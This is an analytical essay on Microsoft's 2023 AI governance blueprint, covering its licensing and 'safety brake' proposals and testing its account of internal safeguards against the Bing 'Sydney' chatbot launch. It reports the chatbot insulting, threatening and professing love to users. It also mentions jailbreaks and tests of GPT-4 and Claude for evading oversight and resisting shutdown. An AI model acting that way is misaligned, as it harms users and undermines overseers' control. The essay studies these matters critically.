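# Microsoft's 2023 report "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future": its proposals, its account of Microsoft's conduct, and how both have held up

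## What Microsoft published in May 2023, and why then

On 25 May 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, a 42-page report on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence and how Microsoft governs its own AI work. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, presented it the same day in a speech in Washington. Smith signed the six-page foreword. The rest has no byline and is written in the company's voice.

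Microsoft also posted Smith's foreword on its blog that day, under the title *How Do We Best Govern AI?* The post summarizes the report, going through the company's proposals one by one and sketching its internal rules. It names OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, only once, as the maker of the AI model GPT-4, and leaves out the important fact that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it. Another important omission is the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had launched three months earlier and which the full report discusses for more than two pages.

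The report has a foreword and two parts. Part 1 makes five public policy proposals to governments, above all the American one. Part 2 describes Microsoft's ethical principles, the internal rules it derived from them and the extra review that its riskier projects go through, with the Bing chatbot as a case study. The two parts fit together a little awkwardly, because Microsoft argued in Part 1 that society should not rely on the self-restraint of AI developers, then spent Part 2 describing its own self-restraint, which it hoped others would copy. Readers can judge the policy proposals on their merits, but they mostly have to take Microsoft's word for what Part 2 says.

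In plain words, the five points of Part 1 are these:

| Point | What Microsoft proposed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Build on safety frameworks that governments already have, starting with one from the US standards agency NIST |
| 2 | Require "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies |
| 3 | Apply existing law to AI applications, and write new law, with licences, for the most capable models and the data centres behind them |
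| 4 | Make AI systems more transparent, and give academics and nonprofits access to AI and computing power |
| 5 | Set up partnerships between governments and companies that use AI against the problems new technology brings |

Point 3 fills more than a third of Part 1 and is the only point that calls for a new government agency. In *Governing AI*, the podcast recording of his Washington speech, Smith called Point 3 the most substantive part of the paper. Points 4 and 5 are softer and mix requests to governments with Microsoft's own offers, such as a yearly public report on its AI work.

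### The months before

On 23 January 2023, about four months before the report, OpenAI (2023) announced a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, which had already invested in 2019 and 2021. In February Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Within days the chatbot turned hostile towards some users under the name Sydney. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, which the new Bing was already using, to the public.

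On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and President Biden attended briefly. The White House (2023) reported that he had stressed the companies' duty to make products safe before releasing them. The meeting covered the transparency, testing and security of AI systems, and officials asked for action in line with existing government guidance, including NIST's. The executives committed only to further discussions. Three weeks later Microsoft made more definite promises in the blueprint, which it described as partly a response to the White House.

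On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to require developers to get a government licence before building or releasing the most powerful AI models. Altman and many of the senators agreed that Congress moved too slowly for AI and that an agency could do better, according to Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft Calls for a New U.S. Agency to Regulate AI* (2023), though the idea was still far from becoming a bill. Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in the blueprint. Its endorsement carries less weight than an unconnected company's would have, because Microsoft had so much money at stake in OpenAI.

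When Microsoft published its report, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and Google had published a policy paper of its own. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was working on a framework for AI law. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* noted, citing the Washington Post, that Smith had already shown Schumer Microsoft's proposals. Microsoft was also promoting AI products. It announced an AI assistant for Windows at its annual developer conference that same week, and Smith used part of his speech to show another assistant turning a memo into slides in 29 seconds. These events don't establish Microsoft's motives, but a company that wanted to influence the rules had good reason to publish proposals while lawmakers were looking for them.

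### Foundation models, and Microsoft's business in them

Much of the blueprint concerns foundation models, which are large AI models that can each be used for many tasks. Engineers used to build a separate, smaller model for each job, such as translation, and train it on many labelled examples. A foundation model learns from a much larger and more general body of material, such as billions of pages of public text, and can then summarise a speech, search legal files or write computer code.

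Microsoft wanted special rules only for the few most advanced AI models, which it called highly capable models, because even their developers cannot fully predict what they will do. Larger models had shown abilities that nobody had seen in smaller versions, and Microsoft admitted that it had sometimes found a model's limits only by letting users try it.

Microsoft proposed different duties for whoever runs an AI application, the model behind it and the data centre where the model runs. When someone types a question into Bing's chatbot, for example, the chatbot is the application. It sends the question through a programming interface (an API) to GPT-4, the model, which runs on chips in a data centre.

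Microsoft had a business at every one of those levels, most strikingly in data centres. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for their exclusive use west of Des Moines, Iowa. Smith told his audience that GPT-4 "was really made in Iowa." According to the blueprint, the supercomputer had more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores and more than 10,000 of the most advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the heavy calculation in training. Each GPU server could move 400 gigabits of data per second, and the machine ranked among the world's top five supercomputers when it opened in 2020. Running a finished model takes less specialised equipment than training one, but it still requires large data centres in several countries. Microsoft operated those for GPT-4 too, through its cloud service Azure.

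Microsoft also sold access to GPT-4 through its Azure OpenAI Service, which let other companies build applications on the model without owning the machinery. It made applications itself, including Bing's chatbot and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and it was OpenAI's main investor. Microsoft did not disclose the size of its January investment, as DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) reported, but Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) put it at $10 billion. Part of Microsoft's support came as credits for its own cloud, which OpenAI spent on training its models, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI*. Under the terms Microsoft (2023) announced, each company could sell products based on the results.

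The proposed rules would have affected Microsoft in several ways. Azure would have needed licences for data centres. Know-your-customer duties would have applied to whichever company dealt with customers directly, often Microsoft. Existing law would have applied to Bing as to any other application. Model licensing would have applied first to OpenAI, and would therefore have affected the value of Microsoft's investment in it.

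Smith was open about this in the speech: "The truth is we fit in at every layer." He added that the plan was not just for big companies, since startups would write applications and any company could build and operate its own data centre. That is a fair description of what the rules would allow, but the figures from Iowa make it less convincing as a guide to who could train the next GPT-4.

Microsoft's tie to OpenAI has since become looser but far more lucrative. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the company's total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

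### What the NIST framework asks of an organisation

The first of the five points relies on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST is the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops technical standards. Congress directed it in a 2020 law to produce guidance on the risks of AI, and it worked on the framework for a year and a half with government agencies, civil society groups and technology companies, including Microsoft.

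The framework sets out four things for an organisation to do, which NIST labels govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that wants software to help decide who gets a mortgage, for example, would govern the risk by naming the people who answer for the system and writing down the rules they work under. It would map the risk by setting out what the software is for, whom its errors could hurt and how. It would measure the risk by running tests, such as checking whether the software turns down applicants of one race more often than similar applicants of another. It would manage the risk by acting on the results, whether by repairing the system, limiting its use or dropping it.

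The NIST framework is voluntary. No regulator checks the work, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so two companies can both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same product. Microsoft wanted to give it more force through government purchasing. It asked for a presidential order requiring companies that sell AI to the US government for important decisions about people to certify their own compliance with the framework. Microsoft also promised to apply the framework to all its AI services, but this required rather little of the company, which had helped to write the framework and considered its internal rules closely aligned with it already.

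Smith hoped that NIST's framework could eventually create a profession of responsible AI specialists, as data protection law had done for privacy. There were no privacy lawyers when Europe adopted its first data protection law in the 1990s, he recalled, and by 2023 the profession's international association had more than 30,000 members.

### Smith's argument for law

Why should a company ask for regulation at all? Smith's answer in the foreword starts from accountability, one of six ethical principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018 and the one it regarded as the bedrock for the others. The argument goes roughly as follows:

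1. Machines can now make decisions that only people could make before.
2. People must keep effective oversight of those machines.
3. The people who design and operate the machines must in turn answer to everyone else.
4. They cannot truly answer to anyone unless the law binds what they decide and do, since in a democracy no person, company or technology stands above it.
5. Technology companies should therefore not be left to set the limits on AI alone.

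This argument is hard to fault, but it stops short of the blueprint's proposals. The law already binds a bank that discriminates in its lending, whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision, and Smith himself said that many uses of AI need only enforcement of existing laws. To conclude that a new agency must license certain models, Microsoft needed the further premise, supplied in Part 1, that the most capable models are unpredictable and that some of the people who build or use them will be careless or malicious. One can accept the five steps and still doubt this claim about technology and people. Google agreed that AI needed regulation but, as Kahn (2023, *Microsoft*) pointed out in Fortune, asked only for existing regulators to extend their work.

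"Control" also has two meanings in the argument. In step 2 it means that an operator can stop a machine that goes wrong, while in steps 3 and 4 it means that the public can hold the operator to account. Law can provide the second kind of control without the first, because a company may obey every rule and still be unable to stop its own system. Microsoft's proposal for safety brakes is meant to address this problem.

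Smith supported the case by comparing AI to social media. Technologists and commentators praised social media as a force for democracy around the time of the Arab Spring, the uprisings of the early 2010s, but about five years later it had also become a weapon against democracy. He took this as a reason to think about the dangers of AI early, while also pursuing its benefits.

CyberScoop reported that critics immediately likened the new calls for regulation to those of Meta, Facebook's parent company, which had asked for rules after a scandal over its users' data. In Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026), Smith made a similar complaint about social media companies that said they wanted legislation and then opposed every bill in Congress, a standard that can reasonably be applied to Microsoft too.

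The first press reports mostly described the five points, though CNN (2023) called the speech "equal parts product pitch and policy proposal". Reuters' *Microsoft chief says deep fakes are biggest AI concern* (2023) led with Smith's worry about realistic fake images and video. The Washington Times (2023) expected the industry's appeal for regulation to delight the Biden administration.

A month later, Smith took the same ideas to Brussels in a speech and in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023), a chapter for a Microsoft report on AI in Europe. He was still arguing for them in July 2026, when *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him complaining that the United States had ended up with regulation of advanced AI but without clear rules.

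## The rules Microsoft asked governments to adopt, and what became of them

Microsoft wanted very little new law for AI applications, a great deal for the few most capable models, and almost as much for the data centres that run them. Governments have since adopted parts of the plan, but hardly any of the licensing it proposed.

### Three layers of rules

For AI applications, Microsoft asked governments to enforce the laws they already had. A company could not escape those laws by telling a judge that "a machine made me do it." Agencies would need new staff to enforce these laws. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would have to hire people who can judge the use of AI in drug trials.

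Microsoft wanted a new agency to license the development and deployment of highly capable models. It also hoped that countries would recognise each other's decisions. In Brussels, Smith compared this to aviation, where common safety standards let an airliner fly to New York without being refitted on the way.

The data centres would need licences of their own. To get one, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps comply with export controls. The blueprint describes data centres as an effective control point. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, can send them abroad almost instantly, but a building full of specialised chips is much harder to move or hide.

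Suppose a developer wants to train a new model and sell it to, among others, an electricity company. Microsoft left some of the order open, but the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer tells the regulator in advance about its large training run.
2. It rents a licensed data centre, or builds one and gets a licence for it. Microsoft called this "know your cloud". The data centre's operator might also report the run, so the regulator would not depend on the developer's honesty.
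3. The developer assesses the model's risks at several checkpoints, looking for dangerous abilities and unexpected breakthroughs.
4. Its own staff and outside experts test the model before release.
5. The regulator licenses the model for certain uses. The conditions depend on the risks that remain and on how well users and regulators can manage them.
6. For sensitive uses, the company that deals with customers directly checks who they are ("know your customer").
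7. Applications label video and audio that the model has made or altered ("know your content").
8. The electricity company tests the model in its own control system and fits a safety brake. The data centre has a second one.
9. Monitoring continues after release.

Steps 2, 6 and 7 make up what Microsoft called KY3C, an idea it borrowed from banks, which must verify their customers' identities, judge how risky they are and watch their transactions for signs of crime. The analogy fits a cloud company with a few large clients better than a chatbot with millions of users. Microsoft admitted that somebody still had to decide who would collect and keep the customer data.

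### The safety brakes

Microsoft took the term from Elisha Otis, who won public trust for the elevator in 1854 by having its cable cut above a crowd and letting his brake catch the car. Governments would decide which AI systems need an equivalent. As a starting point, Microsoft suggested systems that meet four criteria:

- They take decisions or actions that affect large networked systems.
- They process or direct physical inputs and outputs.
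- They operate autonomously or semi-autonomously.
- They pose a significant risk of large-scale harm.

Software that reroutes current across a regional grid would meet all four. A chatbot that answers billing questions for an electricity company would not, even though energy is one of the 16 sectors the US government counts as critical infrastructure. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, Smith (2023) said that relatively few AI systems yet had that kind of control. He wanted the rules in place before more did.

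The brake would have to detect unintended behaviour and disengage the system. Operators would test it regularly, and the data centre would have its own way to intervene if the brake failed. This is sensible engineering, but the elevator comparison makes it look easier than it is. An elevator is safe once it stops, but a power grid has to keep running, so a person or another system must be ready to take over. Microsoft did not discuss that handover. It also wanted operators to be able to prove that humans stay in control at all times, but nobody knew how to prove this about a model whose behaviour even its developers could not fully predict.

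Microsoft itself raised the objection that a capable AI could work around its brakes. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and resist shutdown, and had found neither capable enough. That was a good answer in May 2023, but it covered only two models and could not last. Microsoft more or less conceded this by calling for continued testing and for licences for frontier models. The second brake helps somewhat, because the application doesn't control it, but someone still has to notice the problem in time.

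### Which models would need a licence?

Microsoft proposed starting with a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count, and moving "in short order" to one based on what models can do. It did not specify a number.

The usual estimate of training computation multiplies a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by its training tokens (the word fragments it learns from), and then by six. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to learn from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

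6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ that President Biden set in an executive order in October 2023. The same model would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold. Before the European rules took effect, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, counted three or four existing models above the EU threshold and none above the American one. The choice of threshold alone could decide whether a licensing regime applied to the leading developers of the day or to nobody.

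Computation is a poor measure of danger, as Microsoft acknowledged, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less of it. But developers know how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test against a capability threshold. A rule about advance notice therefore has to rely on something like computation, even if the later decision about release depends on tests.

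Those tests need definitions too. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule is not self-evident and involves value judgements. Microsoft has since had to attempt this in its internal rules for advanced models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Under these rules, it tracks abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and uses advice from outside experts to decide what to test.

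### The case against licences

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. They expected licences to leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, and the security flaws and biases in that AI to spread to thousands of applications. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" when he raised the worry about incumbents with Congress in September 2025.

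Microsoft stood to gain. Under "know your cloud", every developer of a highly capable model would have had to rent from a licensed operator, such as Microsoft, or become one. Microsoft's defence was that few models would need a licence and any company could qualify. This is a fair defence of licensing models, since a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can also afford a compliance department. It is a weaker defence of licensing data centres, because smaller cloud companies would have had to meet the same standards as Microsoft with far less money.

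Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong, and industry capture can also lead to weaker regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might influence AI policy against the public interest. The experts worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided regulation, and most often said the industry would bring it about by setting the agenda. Microsoft's blueprint was plainly an attempt to set the agenda. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst, welcomed this in TechNewsWorld's *The Importance of Microsoft’s 5-Point Blueprint for Public Governance of AI*, because governments that regulate without such guidance may do more harm than good.

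Licensing open models is a harder problem, because a developer that publishes its weights can't check who uses them, monitor what they do with them or take the model back. A licence that required all three would in effect ban open release above the threshold. Few open models came near any plausible threshold in 2023, but in 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version is about the size of the model in the example above. Smith told the senators that the effect on open-source models needed deep consideration, but he offered no solution.

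Kapoor and Narayanan thought the rules could not be enforced, because training keeps getting cheaper. Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took fewer than 400 GPUs and two months to train, at a cost they put below $1 million. With 40 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens, it needed some 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about 400 times fewer than the American threshold, so Falcon alone is not an argument against licensing frontier models. The trend is a better argument. The computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same trend, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would soon take 2.3 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

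According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer thought the same difficulty meant that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules. Surveillance at the frontier need not be that drastic, at least for now. Cloud companies can already tell roughly how much computation a customer uses, and whether it looks like training, without reading the customer's data. But a regulator that wanted to stop a particular ability from spreading would have to watch more and smaller computers every year. Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that licensing might gain a few years. Whether those years are worth having depends on how people would use them, for example to repair software that a new model could attack.

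A last group of critics thought that Microsoft wanted to regulate the wrong thing, since people are harmed by the use of AI and not by a model's weights. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* found licensing especially inadequate if it applied only above a certain scale. Stanford HAI worried that a new AI agency would clash with the many agencies that already had authority, and preferred outside audits and reports of harmful incidents. Carpenter (2024), a study of whether approval like the Food and Drug Administration's would suit advanced AI, found it hard to define the product that a regulator would approve. A drug stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing a model and customers keep connecting it to new tools.

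Microsoft's plan included rules for use, so the disagreement is over whether those rules are enough. They work well when the harm comes from an organisation that a regulator can find, such as a bank or a hospital. They do little against a thief who steals the weights or a criminal who uses the model to break into computers, so for those cases somebody has to examine the model before release. That is a good reason for testing but a weaker one for a licence, unless developers would otherwise ignore bad results. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepted the distinction between regulating use and regulating development. He found the regulation of AI use broadly feasible and the regulation of frontier development, which Microsoft cared about most, much less so.

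According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), American free-speech protections may cover some models or their outputs but do not rule out licensing. The government would, however, have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models, and it could not then take that interest away without fair procedure.

### What governments did

Licensing came closest to adoption in September 2023, when Smith testified in favour of a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The framework included licences for advanced models, an independent oversight body and safety brakes. Congress did not enact the framework.

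Biden's executive order the next month adopted the first step of the process and part of the fourth. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results, but not to get permission. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

States then passed their own laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's in September 2025. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with a similar law. Neither law requires a licence. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models above its threshold to notify the European Commission, test and secure their models, and report serious incidents, but they too can release a model without prior approval.

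At the federal level, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of advanced models in an executive order of 2 June 2026. As Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception* pointed out, the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But later that month the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by early July, but Nolan reported that critics saw them as a licensing regime without legislation or clear rules.

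The Anthropic episode is also the best argument so far for "know your customer". The government's letter concerned foreign users, but the company had no realistic way to check each user's nationality in real time, according to Harmonious Discourse, so it switched the models off for everyone. A working system of customer checks might have allowed a narrower response. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a limited system that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. The AI Act has no express duty of this kind either, as Smith noted in Brussels.

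Microsoft's proposal for safety brakes has had more success in Europe than in America. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in power, water or road traffic, and requires that the people overseeing it be able to stop it safely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules, to December 2027 at the latest. A 2025 Montana law requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy, which is a much weaker requirement than a brake. The closest match to Microsoft's design was a California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and data centre operators to check their biggest customers and be able to cut them off.

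Microsoft probably had little to do with these outcomes. The Commission had included a stop button in its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, two years before the blueprint, and the American plan for customer checks goes back to an order that Trump signed in January 2021. The Senate framework, which never became law, is the most likely case of influence, because the senators used Microsoft's own term, "safety brakes", four months after Microsoft had promoted it.

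### Does Microsoft still want licences?

In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared together before a Senate committee. Microsoft had endorsed Altman's call for licences two years earlier, but Altman now said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Smith's testimony was mostly about electricity, skills and exports. The next month Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, criticised a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Guardian pointed out that this appeared to contradict Microsoft's reported lobbying for the ban, which the Senate later dropped.

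In February 2026 Smith told a summit in India that AI companies already know how they should act on matters such as protecting children and changes to jobs, with or without legislation (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). He was not talking about frontier models, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's warning against relying on companies' self-restraint. In May Microsoft made a voluntary agreement to let the American and British governments' AI institutes test its models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a September post by its chief responsible AI officer, does not mention licensing. But it reports that Microsoft has reorganised its internal standard around models, platform services and applications, so the company has itself adopted the blueprint's layered design.

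By then Smith had begun to change his tone. He told Nolan in July that frontier models need assessment before release and that the government had been right to act against Fable 5, but had only "an export control tool" to do it with. In October he went further in a BBC interview, according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). Smith called voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. He wanted emergency brakes both at the companies that run models and in the cloud, this time for autonomous devices as well as critical infrastructure, and a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. He said the biggest question was whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release, and pointed out that milk and passenger aircraft already go through inspection and certification. A compulsory sign-off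 would in effect be a deployment licence.

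## Microsoft's account of its own safeguards, tested against the Bing chatbot

Microsoft had been setting rules for its own AI work for about five years when it asked governments to set rules for AI too. The system described in Part 2 of the blueprint is thorough on paper. The blueprint uses the Bing chatbot as its case study, which is a hard test of the system because the chatbot had insulted and frightened some of its first users three months before the blueprint came out.

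### From principles to requirements

In 2018 Microsoft adopted six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These are too broad for engineers to apply directly, so in 2019 Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI. The office worked with other teams to write the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for teams that build AI systems. The second version, which Microsoft has published, dates from 2022.

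The Standard turns each principle into goals and each goal into steps a team must take. Under accountability, for example, a team has to write an impact assessment at the earliest stage of design. The assessment sets out what the system is for, whom it could affect besides the customer, how it might harm them and what the team could do about that.

Another goal is to fix a system's predictable or known failures quickly. The team first looks for possible harms by red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. It then measures how often each harm occurs, adds safeguards and tests them. Microsoft calls this cycle "identify, measure and mitigate", which is close to NIST's "map, measure and manage".

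Microsoft improved its rules after outside academics found that speech recognition technology made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. The company consulted a sociolinguist, collected more varied speech to narrow the gap in its own products, and later wrote the lesson into the Standard.

Riskier projects get an extra check, the Sensitive Uses review. Staff must report a project if the foreseeable use or misuse of the system could do any of these things:

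- seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights

A team in the Office of Responsible AI then studies the project's documents and questions its developers. It can consult specialists elsewhere in Microsoft, and it takes the most serious or novel cases to a panel that includes engineers, lawyers and human rights experts. The team then issues requirements beyond those in the Standard, which the developers must meet before they can go ahead.

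Custom Neural Voice, a service that makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice, went through several of these reviews. People about to lose the ability to speak can use the service to preserve their voice, but a fraudster could use it to impersonate somebody. After the reviews, Microsoft limited the service to approved customers and purposes and added checks that the speaker had consented.

Microsoft's review process also led it to turn down a California police department that wanted live facial recognition on its body-worn and in-car cameras. The reviewers thought the technology was not ready for uncontrolled conditions on patrol, and that society needed to debate it and pass laws first. This is good evidence that a review could stop a sale. But Microsoft described no other refused customer in the blueprint, and it gave no figure for how many projects its reviewers had stopped or changed.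 Turning away one police department was also much easier than delaying Bing's relaunch would have been.

### The figures

Microsoft reported more than 600 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2019 and May 2023, almost 150 of them since July 2022. In the foreword, Smith wrote that the pace had quickened "to match the pace of AI advances." The figures barely support this, since the rate rose only about 9%, from about 12.5 reviews a month in the first three years to just under 14 a month in the last 11 months. Microsoft began putting GPT-4 into its products during those 11 months.

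The company also had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, but only a little over a third of them full-time. In March 2023, two months before the blueprint, the press reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product teams put the principles into practice. The blueprint does not mention the layoffs. The headcount could still be accurate, since the Office of Responsible AI remained and most of the 350 had other duties too. But the total is a poor measure of effort, because it can grow even when the company cuts a team of specialists.

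A Responsible AI Council sits above these staff. Smith chairs it with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and a committee of the company's board oversees the whole programme. This senior attention helps a safety team get things done. But the people who settle the hardest questions are also responsible for Microsoft's commercial success, and no outsider has a formal say.

### How Microsoft prepared Bing

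Microsoft began testing GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022, about six months before it launched the new Bing. The testers first tried to get harmful answers from the model with no added safeguards. Other experts then attacked the chatbot in several rounds, and another group used it as ordinary people would.

Red teaming can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is. Microsoft therefore built partly automated tests to check large numbers of responses, and ran them before each change to the product went live. Microsoft said it measured harmful content, claims that the sources do not support, and jailbreaks, in which a user talks the model out of its rules. None of these measures specifically covers how the chatbot behaves late in a long conversation, although Microsoft acknowledged that harm was harder to identify in a conversation than in a single answer.

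The finished chatbot had several safeguards. If a user asked whether a medicine was safe during pregnancy, for example, software called a classifier checked the question for signs of harmful content. The system then gave GPT-4 the text of the top search results and a metaprompt, a set of standing instructions hidden from the user. These included an instruction to base the answer on the search results. Classifiers could also check the answer, and the system could withhold it or change the subject. If the answer passed, the user saw it with links to the sources and a notice that it came from an AI system.

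Microsoft also released the chatbot in stages, starting with a limited preview, so that it could find problems before everyone had access. Finally, it limited the number of turns in each conversation, a turn being one user message and one reply, but it added this safeguard only after the launch.

These are sensible precautions, and Microsoft described them clearly, but the case study omits the Sensitive Uses review, which the blueprint's conclusion calls critical for projects like Bing. Microsoft doesn't say what the reviewers asked for, what they would have accepted as a reason to delay the launch, or whether anyone objected to its date.

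### What users met in February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Its testers soon published conversations full of insults, threats and declarations of love. The chatbot told Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter, that he was ugly, short and overweight, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin (GBH, 2023). O'Brien knew that the chatbot could not think or feel, but was still unsettled.

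The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. Over two hours, the chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for Roose, who came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened," according to Mollman (2023). Sydney was a code name Microsoft had given its chatbot years before.

Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 per day. The problems tended to appear when chats got too long, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. The limit makes technical sense because a language model continues the text it is given, and after two hours most of that text is the conversation, including the model's own strange replies. The standing instructions at the start have less influence as a result. Starting afresh every five messages prevents this build-up, but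 it doesn't repair the model, and it makes the chatbot less useful to people with long questions.

The blueprint covers all this in two sentences under the heading "Limiting conversational drift." It says Microsoft learned during the preview that very long chats could lead to responses that were "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone." The name Sydney appears nowhere in the 42 pages. The description is accurate in a narrow sense, but it leaves out behavior such as comparing a reporter to Hitler. A senator who had missed the news in February would have thought that Bing sometimes rambled. This was a serious omission, because Microsoft was presenting the episode as a lesson to others.

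### What Microsoft could have known before the launch

Microsoft's wording also implies that it discovered the problem in the preview, but there is strong evidence that it had at least been told of something similar before then. On 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about rude replies from a chatbot called "Sidney." When the user, named Gupta, threatened to report the chatbot, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." It also called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed," according to Fortune (February 2023).

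Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, drew attention to the post after the February launch. Digital Trends said Microsoft had reportedly tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia that winter. Futurism found more complaints on the forum, including a conversation from 5 December. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* said the earlier tests called into question the ethics of releasing the chatbot so soon.

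A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models," and that what it learned had informed its work on the new Bing. This makes the blueprint's account harder to accept. If Microsoft was studying the Indian tests, it either missed the hostile conversations or knew about them and failed to prevent more. Either would fall short of the Standard's goal of fixing known problems quickly.

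OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft. In June 2023, a few weeks after the blueprint, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the then unreleased GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* reports that the warning concerned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, which the chatbot did go on to give. But anyone could have given such a general warning about a language model in 2022, so it shows that Microsoft accepted a known kind of risk but is much weaker evidence of whether it foresaw Sydney.

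Scott defended the launch, telling Roose that conversations like Roose's with the chatbot were part of the learning process and that such faults would be "impossible to discover in the lab." This defense has some merit, because testers can easily miss rare faults. If a chatbot turns hostile in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once, while a million conversations with the public would produce about 100 cases. Microsoft had also limited access to the preview, and it responded quickly once the complaints became news.

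This is a good argument for releasing a product in stages, but it doesn't excuse Microsoft for what happened in February. The Indian test was already an early stage outside the laboratory, and it had produced the kind of conversation that Scott thought only the public could reveal. A gradual release makes people safer only if the company reads the complaints from one stage before it starts the next. Microsoft may have learned only in February that chat length was an important cause. If so, its claim about the preview is true, but it omits that the chatbot had already been hostile in the Indian test.

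### Which model did Microsoft test in India?

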